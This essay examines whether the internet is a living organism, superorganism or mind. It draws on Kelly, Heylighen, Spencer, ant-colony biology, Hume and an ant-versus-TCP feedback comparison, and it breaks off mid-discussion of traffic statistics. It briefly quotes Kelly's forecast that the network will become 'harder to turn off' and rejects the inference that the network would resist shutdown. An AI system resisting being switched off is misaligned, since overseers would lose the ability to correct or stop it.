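# Is a large technological system alive or intelligent? Why the intuition is hard to test and often misleads

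## What is being claimed when someone says that the internet is alive or has a mind?

The *global brain* is the idea that people and computers, joined by the internet, form the nervous system of one planetary organism. It is a recent version of an old kind of comparison. Writers have likened the state to a living body since antiquity, and later ones extended the likeness to markets, communication networks and technology as a whole. Some meant it figuratively, some meant it literally, and many moved between the two, which makes it hard to know how to check whether they were right.

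*Technium Unbound*, a 2014 talk in San Francisco by Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired*, is a typical example. Kelly estimated that the world's machinery had one quintillion transistors, fifty-five trillion links and a hundred billion web clicks a day. He calls the total the Technium. He suggested regarding it as a new organism that lives in symbiosis with humanity, said it had large phobias and compulsions of its own, and expected new minds to emerge from its artificial intelligence programs. He had already argued in a 2008 essay that the internet is a superorganism, a word biologists use for a group of organisms, such as an ant colony, so integrated that it functions as one organism.

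The number of transistors measures size. Size, being an organism, and having compulsions are different properties, so a person could accept any one of Kelly's statements and reject the rest.

### Five claims

The most modest claim is that the internet is a complex, self-organising system. A system is complex if it has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from the individual parts, and self-organising if its order arises without anyone planning it. Few people dispute that the internet fits this description. But a hurricane fits it too, because air and water vapour form a spiral with an eye that lasts for days, and nobody thinks a hurricane is alive.

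Calling the internet a living organism is a much stronger claim. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, but the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler gave a workable one in a 1910 lecture, *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities directed at feeding itself, producing offspring, and protecting itself and usually its offspring from disturbance. A lack of offspring would not by itself rule the internet out, since a mule is alive and almost always sterile. Meeting just one of the criteria would not be enough to make the internet alive either, since a thermostat protects the temperature of a room against the weather and is not alive.

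The thermostat also helps clarify what it means to claim that a system has goals. An *agent* is a system whose behaviour is directed at goals and would change if its actions had different effects. A *device* is a system best described by fixed rules from input to output, without reference to goals. Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects a thermostat to the air conditioning, so that it turns on the cooling whenever the room falls below 19 degrees. The thermostat will keep the cooling on as the room gets colder, whereas a person operating the switch would notice and stop. By these definitions the thermostat is a device, even though people say it "wants" the room at 19 degrees. A chess program that searches through the consequences of its moves is a better candidate for an agent, but it is no more alive than the thermostat.

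Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, preferably of several kinds and in unfamiliar circumstances. A sunflower seedling is alive and turns towards the light, but whether that counts as intelligence is debatable at best. Consciousness is different from both life and intelligence. A conscious system has experiences, so it feels like something to be that system. A chess program can beat any human player, but very few people think it would feel anything if it lost.

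The examples suggest that evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support another. Goals do not require life, life does not require much intelligence, and skill at solving problems may not require any experience at all. Showing that the internet is complex is therefore not enough to support the claim that it is conscious, without a further argument connecting the two.

### Which system?

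The word "internet" is also ambiguous. In the editorial *Wiring the global brain* (PESA Agora, 2019), the philosopher of education Michael Peters borrows the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's division of any communication system into content, code and physical infrastructure. Peters complains that accounts of the global brain neglect the physical infrastructure. He cites 2019 figures showing that close to 400 active undersea cables carried 99 percent of internet data traffic.

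Suppose "the internet" means the cables and the routers, the machines that pass data from one line to the next. This system regulates itself in a narrow way, since routers redirect traffic when a line fails. But it does not grow or heal by itself. Crews on ships lay and mend the cables, and factories make the replacements.

The web consists of documents and the links between them, and it runs on top of the cables. On its own, it resembles a library, which does not acquire aims by becoming very large.

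Advocates of the global brain usually mean a third thing, the machines together with their users. Francis Heylighen (2012), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, described the network as the people of the planet plus the computers, knowledge bases and links that connect them. Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is the idea's most persistent academic defender. On his definition, the system contains billions of living, intelligent and conscious beings, so we should expect it to solve problems, and calling it intelligent for that reason adds little. The more interesting question is whether the whole has an ability, an aim or an experience beyond those of its members, which can't be settled by pointing to the members' intelligence.

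Finally, people sometimes mean the firms behind it. According to figures that PESA Agora reproduces, the number of cables partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon rose eightfold in the five years before 2019, and these and similar companies used more than half of all international bandwidth. Firms have goals in the ordinary sense, with managers and budgets to pursue them. When someone says that the internet wants our attention, a company's revenue target may be the whole explanation.

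### From the social organism to the global brain

The ambiguities are older than the internet. Heylighen sorts the forerunners of the global brain idea into three groups. *Organicists* see society as a living body, *encyclopedists* want a universal store of knowledge, and *emergentists* expect a higher level of consciousness to arise from the connections between people. The groups differ in which of the claims listed above they make, and their best writers were often careful about which ones they were making.

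The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, the chief organicist, listed four ways in which societies resemble organisms in *The Social Organism* (1860): they start small and grow in mass, they become more complex as they grow, their parts come to depend on one another, and the whole outlives its parts. He also listed four differences. A society has no definite outer shape, its members do not form a continuous mass, they move about, and all of them can feel, whereas in an animal only a special tissue can.

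Spencer tried to reduce the differences between a society and an organism. He answered the objection that citizens are scattered over the land by saying that the crops and animals between them also belong to the social organism, so no dead space separates its members. This keeps the comparison intact by redrawing the system's boundary. Someone who claims the internet is alive can do the same, adding power stations or users whenever the cables alone don't fit the comparison.

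Spencer conceded, though, that a community "has no corporate consciousness", and he argued that the welfare of its citizens must therefore come first. He reasoned that an animal's parts may rightly serve the whole because the whole can be happy or miserable, whereas a society can be neither. In the founding text of modern organicism, then, Spencer affirms that society is an organism but denies that it has a mind.

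Wheeler made a stronger claim about ant colonies. He held that a colony is a true organism, not just an analogue of one, and reported that treating it as one had repeatedly yielded results in his research. The colony keeps its identity, resists fusion with other colonies, and replaces lost workers by rearing new ones. But he dismissed the idea that something directs it. The Belgian writer Maurice Maeterlinck had attributed the order of a beehive to a "spirit of the hive" that issues decrees and decides when the bees swarm. Wheeler thought postulating such a controller was useless in research and preferred to ask how the individual insects come to cooperate. He did allow that if biology failed to explain the organism, it would be better to appeal to consciousness and the will than to a metaphysical abstraction.

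The novelist H. G. Wells imagined a world memory rather than a body. *World Brain* (Wells, 1937) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, which would index all human knowledge and be kept up by a large staff. The documents would be on microfilm, with complete copies in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa as insurance against war. Wells called it an "all-human cerebrum", but he described an institution with editors. He hoped that it would give human beings a common purpose and did not suggest that it would have purposes itself. Heylighen judges that Wikipedia comes near to this ideal of a world memory but is still far from an active, autonomous brain.

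The emergentists made the strongest claims. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, wrote of a *noosphere*, a layer of thinking substance around the planet. According to the P2P Foundation, he developed the idea alongside the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the philosopher Édouard Le Roy. His 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere* describes the noosphere's anatomy: schools and libraries are its heredity, the world's machines form a single mechanism, and radio, television and the first electronic computers are helping to build its brain. He also thought that something in the human mass was stirring with a purpose.

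Teilhard's best argument concerns ideas such as the modern concepts of the atom and evolution. No single person could have produced either concept or could master it completely, yet everyone who learns them sees further. If that is right, minds in a group achieve things that none of them could achieve alone. But Teilhard was more guarded about consciousness than his reputation suggests. He granted that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared, and he thought the final centring of humanity on itself might take several million years. He also noticed a serious problem with comparing humanity to a brain. Thought in a brain arises from fibres that do not think, while each unit of his collective brain already thinks.

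The British writer Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982. In *The Global Brain and the Evolution of the WWW*, a later version of his argument with figures up to 1994, he asked whether the Earth was growing herself a nervous system. He pointed out that there were very roughly as many people as nerve cells in a human brain. He also cited an estimate that the 1975 telecommunications network was about as complex as a pea-sized piece of brain. With capacity doubling every two and a half years, he wrote, the network could match a whole brain by 2000.

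The arithmetic is plausible, since ten doublings multiply the pea's volume about a thousandfold, to somewhat less than a brain's. But it measures only capacity, and a network with the capacity of a brain might still do nothing that a brain does. Heylighen, who sympathises with the conclusion, calls the head-count a coarse analogy and notes that the usual estimate for the brain is 100 billion cells, not the 10 billion the argument assumed.

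Heylighen is equally critical of the rest of the tradition. He argues that organicists play down conflict and that their analogy has long served those in power. A Roman consul, for example, is supposed to have calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that the hands should not revolt against the other organs. Encyclopedists underestimate how hard it is to organise knowledge that changes and depends on context, and emergentists tend to assume that enough communication will produce a global brain. Heylighen defends the analogy by proposing mechanisms through which links and cooperation could evolve, and he concluded that humanity could not yet count as a superorganism.

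### Emergence, feedback and homeostasis

Emergence is when a whole has a pattern or ability that no single part has. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Emergence is very common and not mysterious, so calling something emergent explains little by itself. Heylighen criticises the emergentists for this: they say that a mind will emerge from the internet, but not how or why it would happen.

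Feedback occurs when the output of a process affects the process itself. Positive feedback amplifies a change. In one of Heylighen's examples, as Wikipedia gains articles, readers have more to correct and extend, so they write more. Negative feedback opposes a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off once a room warms up.

Homeostasis is keeping an internal condition, such as temperature, within bounds despite outside change. A human body stays near 37 degrees by shivering in the cold and sweating in the heat, which requires negative feedback. Writers on living networks sometimes offer fast growth as a sign of life, but such growth comes from positive feedback, which does not keep anything within bounds by itself. To show that the internet has homeostasis, one would have to name the condition being regulated, state its bounds, and show that something brings it back when it drifts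 out of them. Even this would not show that the internet is alive, because a thermostat regulates temperature without being alive.

### When an observation counts as evidence

Most arguments for a living or thinking internet have the same form: organisms do such-and-such, the internet does it too, so the internet is probably an organism. The weakness is that other things may do it as well. The *likelihood ratio* makes this exact. It is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival:

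likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) / P(observation, if the rival is true)

To update a belief, one multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio.

Suppose an undersea cable breaks and traffic flows normally again within minutes. Somebody says that the network has healed itself, as an organism would. Give the observation a probability of 0.9 if the internet is an organism. The rival hypothesis is that the internet is a large piece of engineering, and because engineers wrote the routing software to send data round a break, the probability is 0.9 there too. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. A person who began with a 1 in 100 belief in the organism should still hold it at 1 in 100, however impressive the recovery looked. Had the rival given the recovery a probability of only 0.3, the ratio would have been 3. The odds would then have gone from 1 to 99 up to 3 to 99, which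 is a belief of about 3 in 100. (The probabilities are invented. The point is that the 0.9 for the organism settles nothing until somebody supplies the other number.)

Spencer argued that his four likenesses count as evidence because only organisms and societies share them, and he gave crystals as an example of a thing that grows in a different way. But crystals are easy to rule out. A railway company also starts small and grows, develops departments that cannot run without one another, and outlives everyone who worked for it, and it does so because people with ordinary aims keep building, hiring and replacing. Spencer would have answered that the company is an organ of society, but that assumes what he set out to prove. The serious alternative to a living internet is that the internet is like the railway company, a very large artefact that living people maintain for their own reasons. If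 that were true, the internet would almost certainly still show all four likenesses.

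## How far is the internet like an organism or an insect colony?

Ant colonies are the best precedent for a living internet. Many biologists count a colony as an organism, even though its ants have separate bodies and move independently. If they are right, the internet isn't ruled out as an organism just because its computers and people are scattered. It would still need the other features that make a colony an organism.

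### What biologists mean by a superorganism

These colonies belong to *eusocial* insects, which include all ants and termites and several species of bees and wasps. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* (Sgolastra, 2025) lists three marks of eusociality. Colony members care for the young together, generations overlap so that offspring help to raise their siblings, and one or a few individuals reproduce while the others, typically sterile, do the work. Wheeler likened the queen to an egg and the worker castes to the tissues of a body. The likeness also holds in evolutionary terms, because a sterile worker, like a liver cell, leaves no descendants and passes on its genes only through the relatives it keeps alive.

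Castes are groups of colony members with different bodies for different jobs. Some species of the ant genus *Pheidole* have a soldier caste as well as smaller workers. *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) describes how a colony keeps the two in proportion. Soldiers give off a chemical that stops larvae from developing into soldiers. When there are too many soldiers, few larvae become soldiers, and when there are too few, the chemical is scarce and more larvae do. The ratio recovers over a few generations of workers, which is homeostasis at the level of the colony.

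Colonies can also evolve as units, since a colony that forages or defends itself well may found more daughter colonies. Canciani and colleagues recount that the word "superorganism" went out of fashion after the 1960s, when biologists began to favor explanations based on genes and kinship. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober later revived it, defining a superorganism as a colony in which natural selection acts more strongly between colonies than within them. Selection between colonies requires lasting differences among them. *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity* (Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman, 2013) reports 94 field trials on 17 colonies over three years, which found differences in foraging activity that persisted from year to year. Daughter colonies must also inherit these differences, and the trials alone do not show that they do.

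Some biologists define a superorganism more strictly. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) discusses Boomsma's proposal that a colony becomes a superorganism only when its workers are irreversibly committed to being workers before they are adults. Under this definition, a group whose helpers can still leave, mate and breed is a society, so humanity would not qualify as a superorganism.

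### Much cooperation and little conflict

In *Beyond society* (2009), the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann propose a more general definition of an organism, based on the near-unanimous cooperation of its parts. They reason that all organisms descend from groups of simpler units that once lived separately, as the ancestors of our cells did. They argue that several traits people usually associate with organisms are not essential, including physically connected parts, development from a single cell, and membership of a single species.

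This definition helps advocates of the global brain because it makes two of the differences Spencer conceded between a society and an animal irrelevant. Those differences are that a society has no definite outer shape and that its members do not form a continuous mass.

But the definition requires the parts to cooperate, not merely interact. In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, Queller and Strassmann (2016) point out that a malaria parasite interacts with its host's body in many ways, yet few people would call the two one organism, because each is adapted to thwart the other. Another of their examples is *Cymothoa exigua*, a marine crustacean that damages a fish's tongue until it withers, then attaches itself to the stump. It seems to serve as a replacement tongue, but it is still a parasite, and fish that carry it can suffer tissue damage, anaemia and stunted growth.

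Even a beehive has some conflict. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker that has never mated can still have sons. She shares half of her genes with a son, a quarter with a brother, and only an eighth with the son of a half-sister. Since a honeybee queen mates with many males, most workers in a hive are half-sisters. Each worker would therefore pass on more genes by laying her own eggs, but she also gains by stopping the others from laying theirs. Workers do stop one another from reproducing. Biologists call this worker policing, and Bourke counts it among the main processes that keep such colonies stable. A superorganism can therefore start with conflicting interests, as long as something suppresses the conflict.

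### The internet, trait by trait

The table compares an insect colony with the internet in the narrow sense of cables, machines and software.

| Trait | Insect colony | Internet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Members resist merging with other colonies | Any machine that follows the protocols can join | Fails for the whole, though single networks have borders |
| Metabolism | Turns food into energy and new insects | Turns electricity into computation and heat | Partial match |
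| Repair | Rears replacements for lost workers | Reroutes traffic, while people replace the hardware | Partial match |
| Reproduction | Founds new colonies | Has no offspring | Fails |
| Inheritance | Daughter colonies inherit genes | People copy programs, but nobody copies the whole | No clear sense for the whole |
| Selection | Acts between colonies | Has no population of internets to act on | Fails |
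| Conflict among parts | Present but suppressed | Absent among routers, common among users | Depends on what the parts are |

The internet has something like a metabolism in that it takes in energy and uses it to run. But an animal also builds its body from what it eats, while a data centre's servers are supplied by mines and chip factories. We could count the mines and factories as part of the system, but then the industrial economy would have the metabolism, and the internet would be one of its products.

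The internet resembles an insect colony more closely in how it handles damage. A honeybee colony can lose many workers, and the internet can lose a cable, and both carry on because other parts take over the work. But in many ant species a single mated queen can found a new colony by herself, while no part of the internet could grow into another internet. The knowledge of how to build one is in engineers' heads and manuals.

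A defender can reply that a mule doesn't reproduce either. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) distinguishes two sides of a unit. It has a physiological side if it feeds, regulates and maintains itself as an integrated whole, and an evolutionary side if natural selection can act on it. A mule has only the physiological side, and a virus has only the evolutionary side. Perhaps the internet is like the mule, but a mule gets its organs from a horse and a donkey, whose ancestors had been under natural selection for many millions of years. The internet has no such ancestry, so any self-maintenance it shows needs another explanation, and the work of its engineers is an obvious one.

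Inheritance and selection make more sense for the internet's parts than for the whole. Programmers copy software and alter the copies, and users abandon the versions that work badly. Networks also compete for users. France's Minitel, a national system of terminals on telephone lines, closed in 2012 after the web had drawn away its users. This is a kind of selection, but typewriters went through it too. It favours whatever people are willing to pay for, so it gives no reason to expect a network to develop aims that its customers don't share.

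The internet does not meet Queller and Strassmann's definition, whether its parts are taken to be the machines or the users. Routers and cables do not conflict, but like the cogs of a watch, they did not evolve to cooperate and have no interests that cooperation could serve. Users do have interests, and these clash constantly. Criminals send fraudulent emails, firms fight over the same customers, and governments break into one another's networks. Spam filters and firewalls are a little like worker policing, but they have not brought conflict nearly as low as it is in a beehive.

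### Heylighen's case for a living society

The table understates the advocates' argument, because the best of them do not claim that the cables are alive. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, applies the claim to global society, meaning all people and their artefacts, and treats the computer network as its nervous system.

According to Heylighen, sociologists abandoned the comparison because they associated organisms with rigid hierarchy and central command, which fits modern societies badly and brings totalitarian states to mind. He answers that biologists now describe organisms as decentralised adaptive systems, in which order arises from many parts responding to one another. The immune system, for example, is spread throughout the body. If organisms are decentralised too, the main objection to calling society an organism no longer applies.

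Removing an objection does not establish the conclusion, since a flock of starlings is decentralised but is not an organism. Heylighen therefore adds a definition of life from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A system is *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components and so separates itself from its environment. A living cell, for example, constantly makes and recycles its own molecules. On this view, a living system need not reproduce, and copying itself is not enough to make a system alive, since computer viruses copy themselves and are not alive.

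Heylighen argues that society fits the definition because people and artefacts together produce more people and more artefacts. The definition also requires that each component come from other components of the same system. A country doesn't meet this condition because it imports goods, people and knowledge, and companies and families don't meet it either. Only global society has nothing comparable outside it to import from.

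Heylighen next matches society's functions to an organism's, using a scheme by the systems theorist James Grier Miller. Mines and harvests take in material as a mouth does, refineries digest it, roads and pipelines circulate it, and sewers and chimneys get rid of the waste. Reporters and scientists act as senses, and libraries as memory. His most interesting example is the market, where the price of a scarce good rises, producers make more of it, and the price falls again. Through this negative feedback, society can regulate itself without a central controller.

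Finally, Heylighen treats self-production as a matter of degree, so a system has more of it when it produces more of its own organisation. He thinks society becomes more like a superorganism as technology advances, for two reasons. Technology lets society depend less on what it finds in nature. It also reduces friction in transport and communication, which leads to finer division of labour and closer cooperation, and these require better information processing.

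This argument is serious, partly because it fails for most social systems. But it needs several adjustments to succeed for the planet. Maturana and Varela restricted their concept to biological organisms and required the system to produce its own physical boundary. Heylighen relaxes this requirement. He says that the atmosphere and the Earth's crust already enclose society, and that a hermit crab is no less alive for using a shell it found. He is right about the shell, but the crab still produces a boundary of its own, its skin. He also suggests that police, courts and armies mark society's boundary as an immune system marks a body's, though in practice they mostly guard one part of global society against another.

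Matching functions has a different weakness. Any large settlement will have ways to bring in food and remove waste, because its inhabitants eat and excrete. We would see both whether or not the settlement itself was alive, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A thing can also take the place of an organ while working for itself, as the fish's false tongue does. Similarly, a search engine may serve as society's memory while the company that owns it runs it for its shareholders.

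The prediction about technology wrongly equates dependence with low conflict. Trade and communication make people depend on one another more, but that dependence can also create conflict. A country that buys its fuel from a rival, for example, has a new reason to quarrel with it.

Heylighen himself thinks human society probably resembles sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can also survive alone, more than it resembles an ant colony, because people remain torn between their own interests and the group's. He also says that whether society is strictly a superorganism matters less than how useful it is to model it as one. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but the model could be useful even if society is not literally an organism.

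### Zimmer's objection

The science writer Carl Zimmer complained that such uses take away the word's meaning. *Facebook Is Not A Brain, And Other Failed Metaphors* (Zimmer, 2010) was a reply to the journalist Robert Wright, who had suggested that the internet might have turned humanity into one giant superorganism. Zimmer accepts that "superorganism" is a metaphor even for ants, but he thinks it is a great one because biologists find more parallels the longer they look: specialised types of member, chemical signals that coordinate them, and collective decisions that determine whether the colony survives and founds others. He then asks what collective decision Facebook had produced, apart from getting the actress Betty White onto *Saturday Night Live*, and how such decisions had let some superorganisms survive while others died. Wright describes only one superorganism, so there can be no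 selection among superorganisms.

Heylighen could answer the question about decisions by saying that the market determines how much wheat the world grows without any individual deciding it. His only answer to the question about survival would be that life doesn't require selection, which follows from his definition but not from Zimmer's.

Heylighen and Zimmer disagree partly because they define "superorganism" differently, Heylighen by a physiological criterion and Zimmer by a largely evolutionary one. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* (2023) avoids this confusion by coining a separate term, "economic superorganism", for the tightly integrated societies that farming produces in both ants and people. It holds that no humans are superorganisms in the way insects are.

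Still, Zimmer's point is about more than wording, because the word "superorganism" leads people to expect certain behavior. A biologist who hears that a colony is a superorganism will expect its members to make sacrifices for it, and Sgolastra reports that sick individuals in some colonies do leave the nest, which protects the rest. Selection between colonies can explain this, since colonies whose members behave that way are more likely to survive. A single global network with no rivals and no offspring has no such history of selection. Someone who calls it a superorganism in Heylighen's sense and then expects it to defend itself is relying on the biological sense without justification.

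### When an analogy supports a conclusion

David Hume made the classic study of this kind of mistake in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). One of his characters, Cleanthes, argues that since the world resembles a machine, and machines come from minds, the world probably comes from something like a human mind. The sceptic Philo accepts the method but points out that the world also resembles an animal, since matter circulates through it, it repairs its losses, and each part works to preserve both itself and the whole. Cleanthes objects that the world has no sense organs and no seat of thought, and so looks more like a vegetable. Philo replies that vegetables come from seeds, so perhaps comets are the seeds of worlds. When a third character protests that there is no evidence for anything so wild, Philo agrees, because he has been arguing all along that they have no evidence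 to settle how worlds begin.

In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Philo's comparisons are about as good as Cleanthes's, but they lead to incompatible conclusions, so resemblance alone can't tell us which conclusion to draw. Comparisons with the internet have the same problem. The internet resembles a brain because signals pass between its nodes, a road network because traffic flows through junctions and gets congested, and a library because people store documents in it. Of the three, only the brain thinks. Listing more resemblances to a brain won't show that the internet thinks if someone else can list more resemblances to a road network or a library.

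A shared trait supports a further one if one causes the other or something else causes both, and if the same causal link operates in the new case. In another example from Hume, people could reasonably presume from the circulation of blood in frogs and fishes that it also circulates in humans. Some went on to infer that sap circulates in plants, and experiments proved them wrong. Frogs and humans both have a heart, which pumps the blood around. Plants have vessels with fluid in them but no heart, so they lack the trait that causes circulation in the animals.

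The same check applies to the claim that the internet is alive. An animal that heals its wounds probably has other ways of staying alive, such as fleeing danger, because natural selection tends to produce both. The internet recovers from a broken cable because engineers wrote software to do that. That software doesn't make it likely that the internet would also resist being switched off.

### Harvester ants and internet traffic

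One comparison between ants and the internet is precise enough to test. Harvester ants in the deserts of the American Southwest search for scattered seeds. The ants lose water in the heat and regain it from the fats in the seeds, so a colony wastes water if it sends out foragers when food is scarce. No ant knows how much food there is, but foragers return quickly when seeds are plentiful because each one almost always stays out until it finds a seed.

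Returning ants meet waiting ants in a narrow tunnel at the nest entrance and touch them with their antennae. Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon introduced imitation ants coated with different smells to test what the waiting ants respond to (*Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions to Leave*, 2013). Foraging increased only when the imitations smelled of both a forager and food.

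Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, turned this into a rule. They divided time into short, equal slots and wrote α(n) for the average number of ants leaving in slot n:

α(n) = max[ α(n−1) − q·D(n−1) + c·A(n) − d, α_min ]

Here A is the number of foragers that return with food and D is the number that leave. Each return raises the rate by c, and each departure lowers it by q because another ant takes a while to move up to the meeting point. The rate also falls by d in every slot, but never below a small minimum, α_min, since a few ants leave even if none return. The actual number of departures varies randomly around α(n).

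Suppose α is 0.50 and c and q are both 0.05. If one ant leaves and two return, the new rate is 0.50 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.55. If one leaves and none return, it is 0.45. When d is zero, the rate is steady on average if c·A equals q·D. The colony then sends out c/q ants for every ant that returns, and no ant needs to know that ratio or count anything.

To test the rule, the researchers prevented foragers from returning for about three minutes of a 20-minute observation and counted the ants on film. They ran 62 of these trials with 13 colonies in New Mexico in 2009 and 2010. They fixed q at 0.05, d at zero and the minimum at 0.01 ants per second. For each trial, they fed the real returns into the model and chose the value of c that best reproduced the real departures.

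The simulated departures fell after the interruption and recovered after a lag, much as the real ones did. But the researchers chose c separately for each trial, so a good match is partly a result of the fitting. When they applied c from two of a colony's trials to its other trials, the error changed by 15.5 percent on average. Chance alone changed it by 13 percent when foraging was slow, but by only 2.6 percent when it was fast. The simulated ants also followed the returns more closely than real ants do, which Prabhakar and colleagues attribute to influences the model leaves out, such as the shape of the nest.

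A computer sending a file over the internet faces a similar problem, since it has no direct measure of how much capacity is free. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) solves this with feedback. The receiving computer acknowledges the packets of data that arrive. While acknowledgements keep arriving, the sender raises its rate by a fixed amount, often one packet per interval. When a packet goes missing, the sender usually halves its rate.

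Prabhakar and colleagues compared their ants only with computer networks in general. Suen and Navlakha (2022), in *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems*, worked out the comparison with TCP and found that the two rules are not identical. TCP increases by addition and decreases by multiplication. If departures and returns are averaged, the ants' rule becomes approximately

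r(t) = (1 − q)·r(t−1) + c·r(t−T)

where r is the rate of departures and T is the length of a foraging trip. Both the increase and the decrease are now multiples of an earlier rate.

The difference affects how capacity is shared. Suppose two computers share a line that carries 100 packets a second, one sending 80 and the other 20. When the line overloads, both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Both then add 25, which fills the line again at 65 and 35. After another round they are at 57.5 and 42.5. Halving shrinks the gap and adding leaves it unchanged, so the shares move towards equality. If both had doubled their rates instead of adding 25, they would have returned to 80 and 20. Suen and Navlakha suggest that increasing by multiplication suits the ants, because neighbouring colonies compete for seeds and have no reason to share them equally.

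This analogy works because it specifies the mechanism, and it supports conclusions about whatever depends on it. For example, when trips take longer, feedback arrives later and the rate climbs more slowly in both ants and computers.

Whether either system has a mind does not depend on the mechanism. TCP is a useful control case because its nature is already known. Engineers wrote every line of it, it runs on ordinary phones, and it needs no understanding of the network, only a number that goes up and down. Since a mindless program can regulate itself this way, a similar rule in an ant colony does not make it more likely that the colony thinks. The similarity also doesn't make the internet any more alive. Bacteria that grow by a fixed amount and then split in two match TCP's rule more closely than the ants do, and biologists explain their behaviour by the build-up of proteins that trigger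 division.

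## What evidence has been offered that the internet is a superorganism, and does it hold up?

Most writers who call the internet a superorganism never say what observation would prove them wrong, but Kevin Kelly tried to in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* (2008). He looked for "a falsifiable claim and evidence", complaining that people had treated the idea as poetry or mysticism.

He claims that all the computers that communicate online, which he calls the One Machine, form a superorganism that has its own behaviour and is smarter than any single computer in it. Because he believes that life, intelligence and consciousness come in degrees, he divided the claim into four levels, which he also regards as stages of growth. In 2008 he suspected that the One Machine had passed through the first two and was entering the third. He ended his description of each level with a prediction.

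| Level | Kelly's evidence in 2008 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| I. Manufactured superorganism | It has a boundary, uses energy and grows | It will keep growing, its data will follow daily patterns of use, and its power per kilogram will approach an organism's |
| II. Autonomous superorganism | Its traffic has the same pattern at every time scale, and feedback controls it | Within a decade there will be more such patterns, more stabilising feedback and more autonomous traffic management |
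| III. Autonomous and smart | Google and Amazon learn, and they seek energy, money and talent | It will learn more languages, answer more questions, anticipate more of our actions, process more money, create more wealth and become harder to turn off |
| IV. Autonomous and conscious | Only a hint: some faulty packets have unknown origins | It will develop a controlling map of itself and a sense of "otherness" |

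A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it, which is an easy standard to meet. As with the broken undersea cable, Kelly's evidence supports his claim only if it is less likely under the rival hypothesis than under his own. The rival hypothesis here is that engineers and companies build and extend the internet because people pay for it.

### Growth, power and the daily rhythm

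Kelly calls the lowest level almost trivial, and the evidence for it is mostly accurate. He put the internet's growth at about 66 percent a year, and it has kept growing. But any manufacturer of network equipment would have forecast continued growth in 2008 without assuming the internet was a superorganism.

He also compared the internet to a beehive. A single bee can't regulate the hive's temperature, but thousands of bees fanning their wings can, and he thought the flow of data similarly depends on the whole. The comparison has some merit, because the internet does keep congestion within bounds. But it acquired this ability through an ordinary engineering repair. In October 1986, a connection between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson, an engineer at one of the sites, worked out why, and the repair led to TCP's rule for slowing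 down when packets go missing.

The comparison of metabolic rates is weaker. Kelly reports that the cells of organisms at rest use 1 to 10 watts per kilogram and that the most efficient common servers of 2005 used 11. But a range that wide will include many machines by chance. A laptop that weighs 1.5 kilograms and draws 15 watts uses 10 watts per kilogram, while an electric kettle uses about 2,000, and neither figure is evidence of whether the appliance is alive. Kelly expected the figure for the whole internet to fall as the network grew, but some of its newest parts use more power per kilogram. Nvidia's DGX H100, an AI server from 2022, weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, which is nearly 80 watts per kilogram. That is one type of server at full load, and it isn't clear how anyone would weigh the whole internet to test Kelly's prediction.

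Internet traffic does have a daily rhythm. *Scaling in Internet Traffic* (Fontugne, Abry and colleagues, 2017) describes a three-day recording from a Japanese academic network in June 2013, in which the packet rate was about twice as high during working hours as at night. Kelly says such rhythms resemble a heartbeat, and heavy congestion the irregular beat of a diseased heart. But a heart makes its own rhythm, which is why a transplanted heart keeps beating after surgeons have cut its nerves. The internet's daily rhythm comes from when people work and sleep, as does the similar rhythm in an office building's electricity use.

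### Bursts at every time scale

Kelly's most technical evidence is an observation about traffic statistics, which he credits to researchers such as Reginald Smith. In *The Dynamics of Internet Traffic*, Smith (2008) reviewed work on self-organisation, oscillations and other complex behaviour in the network, including comparisons with biology.

The argument starts with telephone traffic. When many people make calls independently, the number of calls that start each second follows a Poisson distribution, and the variation averages out over longer periods. If 100 calls start per second on average, the typical deviation is 10, or 10 percent. Over 100 seconds, the average is 10,000 calls and the typical deviation is 100, or 1 percent.

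Leland, Taqqu and colleagues (1994), in *On the Self-similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic*, found that computer traffic does not average out like this. They recorded hundreds of millions of packets between 1989 and 1992 at Bellcore, a telephone research company in New Jersey. They then plotted 27 hours of traffic at five time scales, from packets per 100 seconds down to packets per hundredth of a second. The plots looked much alike, apart from a hint of a daily cycle in the coarsest one. At every scale, bursts consisted of smaller bursts with lulls between them. Simulated Poisson traffic, by contrast, became featureless noise when they counted packets over more than a few hundred milliseconds.

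A process that looks statistically alike at different time scales is *self-similar*, or scale-invariant. The Hurst parameter, H, measures how slowly its variation averages out. When one averages the traffic over m intervals, the typical deviation shrinks in proportion to

m^(H − 1)

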